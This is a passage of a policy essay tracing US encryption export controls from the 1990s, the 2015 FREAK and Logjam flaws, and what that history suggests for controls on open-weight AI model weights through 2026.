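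Later that year President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department. This changed less than it seemed to, because State Department staff moved too and Commerce excluded encryption from its usual exceptions for published software and for goods already available abroad. In 1997 and 1998, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover keys. The government dropped that condition in September 1998, but by then customers wanted 128-bit products.

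Congress was losing patience with the export controls, and a bill to free most encryption exports had passed five House committees when Vice President Al Gore announced in September 1999 that the administration would relax the rules itself. Under the regulations of January 14, 2000, key length hardly mattered. Companies could export "retail" products, which were widely sold and not customised, after one government review that was supposed to take 30 days. Other products generally needed a licence only for government customers. Anyone could post open-source encryption code online after notifying the Commerce Department. The European Union lifted most of its internal controls in June 2000, and the United States matched it in July.

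The Commerce Department still controls encryption, but lightly. Exporters can ship most products under a licence exception, sometimes after a review. They may need a licence to sell codebreaking tools or large network equipment to foreign governments, and bans on exports to sanctioned countries and forbidden end users still apply. Published source code is outside the regulations, and since 2021 its author has had to notify officials only if the code uses non-standard cryptography. The same rules apply to published object code if its source code is also public.

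### What weak keys cost

Volunteers and activists spent the late 1990s proving how weak the exportable keys were.

| Date | Key | Equipment | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | 40-bit | About 250 university workstations | 3.5 hours |
| June 1997 | 56-bit (DES) | Thousands of volunteers' computers | 96 days |
| February 1998 | 56-bit (DES) | A larger volunteer network | 39 days |
| July 1998 | 56-bit (DES) | One purpose-built machine, costing under $250,000 | 56 hours |

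A 128-bit key has 2^72 (nearly 5 × 10^21) times as many possible values as a 56-bit key, so no machine of this kind could have found one.

Many websites and browsers also still supported weak "export-grade" encryption in 2015, after the rules that led to it had been relaxed. That year, researchers disclosed two attacks that exploited it. The first, FREAK, let an attacker who controlled part of a connection trick the browser and the website into using a 512-bit RSA key. RSA keys have to be much longer than DES keys because an attacker can break them by factoring a large number rather than trying every value. About 37% of web servers with trusted certificates were vulnerable, and an attacker could factor a key with roughly $100 of rented computing power. The second, Logjam, affected about 8% of the million most popular websites. After a week of preparation, an attacker could break a typical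 vulnerable connection in about a minute.

There is little public evidence that criminals used either flaw before browser makers fixed them. Engineers share the blame, since they had 15 years to remove the old code. Freethink's *Governing AGI* claims that the 40-bit standard "became the global default", which is slightly overstated, because Americans could get 128-bit versions of the main browsers. But the weak option remained in software that Americans used long after it had stopped helping the NSA.

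### Why the government gave way

Diffie and Landau rank the internet as the most important cause, because online commerce created a demand for encryption that the government could not ignore. The other causes are easier to weigh if we ask which part of the export rules of 2000 each can explain.

The United States relaxed its export controls on cryptography mainly because they were costing American companies sales. The new rules most helped companies that sold ordinary products abroad, and Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president, needed Silicon Valley's support.

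The availability of foreign encryption products made the companies' complaints credible. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 such products from 35 countries in June 1999, though they could confirm strong algorithms in only 167. Foreign competition can't be the whole reason the controls were relaxed, because a Swedish firm that later moved to Switzerland had been selling cipher machines since before the Second World War, and the controls still lasted for decades. Competition mattered much more once there was a mass market for encryption that the companies could lose.

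The National Research Council supported relaxing export controls because of the protection encryption offers. That protection also gave the government its own reason to relax them. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, but companies were unlikely to build strong security into products they could not export.

Free copying mainly explains why controls on source code were relaxed. Foreign programmers could add encryption to an open-source American operating system themselves, whatever the export rules required. But large companies obeyed the 40-bit limit for years after PGP had spread around the world, so copying did not defeat the controls on commercial products.

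The free-speech cases also mostly concerned source code. Neither appeals court had ruled on object code, the form in which companies sold retail software, so the cases can't explain why the government relaxed controls on that software. Still, the government had a strong motive to avoid a Supreme Court decision, and the new rules gave it grounds to ask the Ninth Circuit to end Bernstein's appeal.

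### The lesson for open weights

On July 24, 2026, more than 25 technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, according to SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026). The letter, as posted on Microsoft's website, compares the choice to earlier decisions about open-source software. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, similarly argued on an Andreessen Horowitz podcast that open source has historically sped up innovation, and that governments are rushing to regulate AI before they understand it (*Steven Sinofsky*, Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026).

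Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* compares restrictions on AI models with earlier policy on encryption. Criminals and hostile states were never going to use the Clipper chip, because they could get encryption without a back door. Coin Center argues that restrictions on American models would likewise bind defenders and leave attackers free to use something else. An article in Just Security adds that closing down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

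The history of encryption controls only partly supports this argument. The government failed to stop PGP, which anyone could copy. But it did keep strong encryption out of most commercial products for years, and Diffie and Landau call export control "remarkably effective" at this. The flaws of 2015 came from products whose makers had complied, so the evidence that such controls do harm is separate from the evidence that they fail. A rule against publishing the weights of strong American models could well succeed, because companies like Meta and Google would obey it, and it would do real harm for the same reason.

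### Scarce chips and dangerous tools

One programmer could write PGP, and Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips and, by SB 1047's definition, more than $100 million, so a government can find the few companies able to do it before they publish anything. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) therefore argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, though developers lose control once the weights are out. The November rule on renting chips through foreign data centres applies at one such chokepoint.

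But chip controls have not kept China far behind. Another Lawfare article argues that the gap narrowed while the US tightened the controls over three years, and that trying to preserve the American lead may have sped up its loss. The second claim is hard to test, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their developers could have bought any chips they wanted.

The foreign supply of strong AI models may be easier to slow than the foreign supply of ciphers was in the 1990s. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand and of distillation, which means copying a rival model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of queries. If Kratsios is right, the controls failed to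 keep the servers from Moonshot, but the company relied on American chips and an American model, whereas foreign cryptographers had needed only published mathematics.

Encryption and AI models also differ in the harm they can do. A cipher can hide a crime, but a model with strong hacking skills might break into a hospital's computers, although Project Glasswing's partners have used such a model for defence.

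An "export-grade" AI model would also harm most users much less than export-grade encryption did, with security researchers the main exception. A 40-bit cipher is weak for everyone who uses it, whereas a model that refuses to write attack code can still draft letters and fix most bugs as well as before.

An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a "terrible idea" but says there is no reason to exempt their developers from duties to reduce risk. Amodei similarly denied wanting a ban on Chinese models and called for mandatory safety tests before any model's release, according to Reason's *China has become an excuse to crack down on AI freedom* (2026). This middle position seems to fit the history of encryption better than a general rule against controls, because the Commerce Department kept reviewing many products after 2000 and the industry still grew.

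### Are weights speech?

Lawyers disagree about whether the source-code cases cover model weights. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An article in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because developers make them out of human expression.

The reasoning in Bernstein favours the first view. The judges protected source code because people write it for other people to read. Model weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads to learn what a developer thinks, so they are closer to object code, which the judges did not rule on. But researchers do study weights and share them to make scientific points, so a court might protect some publications of weights and not others.

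Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks the answer is unclear but advises legislators to include free-speech safeguards in any licensing scheme. Judging by the defects the Ninth Circuit found, these would be a narrow list of dangers, a firm deadline for officials and a quick appeal to a judge. Under Junger, the government would also have to show that restricting an American model directly reduces the harm, which it would struggle to do if anyone can download an equally capable Chinese one.

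### American policy on weights since 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration's July 2024 study assessed how much risk open-weight models add beyond that of closed models and other existing tools. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government gather evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew.

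In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the first export controls on model weights, covering closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. It was consistent on one point, since it did not restrict what anyone could already download, though the forum essay *The Open-Weight Paradox* calls the exemption for published weights a contradiction. In May 2025, days before most of the rule was due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The formal repeal came only in November 2026.

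By then the administration had itself used export law against closed models, in the June 2026 directive that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The export control specialist Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the directive was an "is-informed" letter, the kind of individual notice that catch-all controls allow. It applied to foreigners inside the United States because American law can treat sharing controlled technology with them as an export. Fable 5 was available again by early July. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Fortune (2026) that the government had been right to act but "only had one regulatory tool it could use". Officials had turned to export control in the 1990s for much the same reason, since they had no realistic prospect of a domestic law against encryption.

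The administration also considered in July whether to ban American companies from running Chinese models, Reason reports, and Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation. The government had imposed neither by mid-October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower measures, such as limits on government purchases and technical defences against distillation. As of December 2026, American developers can generally still publish model weights without an export licence.

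### How far behind open weights are

The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and the International Center for Law & Economics thinks Kimi K3 may have cut the gap between them and the best closed models to "quarters rather than years". This is consistent with the gap of four to eight months in the data AISI cited in 2025.

The gap in hacking ability is less certain. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that Moonshot and Z.ai released strong open models around the week of the June directive, but says this does not prove they had caught up with Mythos.

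Usage has shifted toward Chinese models faster than ability has. OpenRouter is a marketplace that connects developers to many models. Chinese open-weight models made up under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. The figure overstates the Chinese share of all AI use, because OpenRouter attracts customers who compare prices and many users of closed models go straight to the provider. It still shows that many customers have a substitute ready if American models become harder to get.

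With a lag of months, requiring a licence to publish American weights would soon stop being useful for any particular model. A law could end each restriction when an equally capable model became available elsewhere, borrowing the test from the January 2025 rule's exemption for weaker closed models. Encryption exporters had no such protection, and American companies were still waiting for permission to sell 56-bit products when their customers were asking for 128-bit ones.
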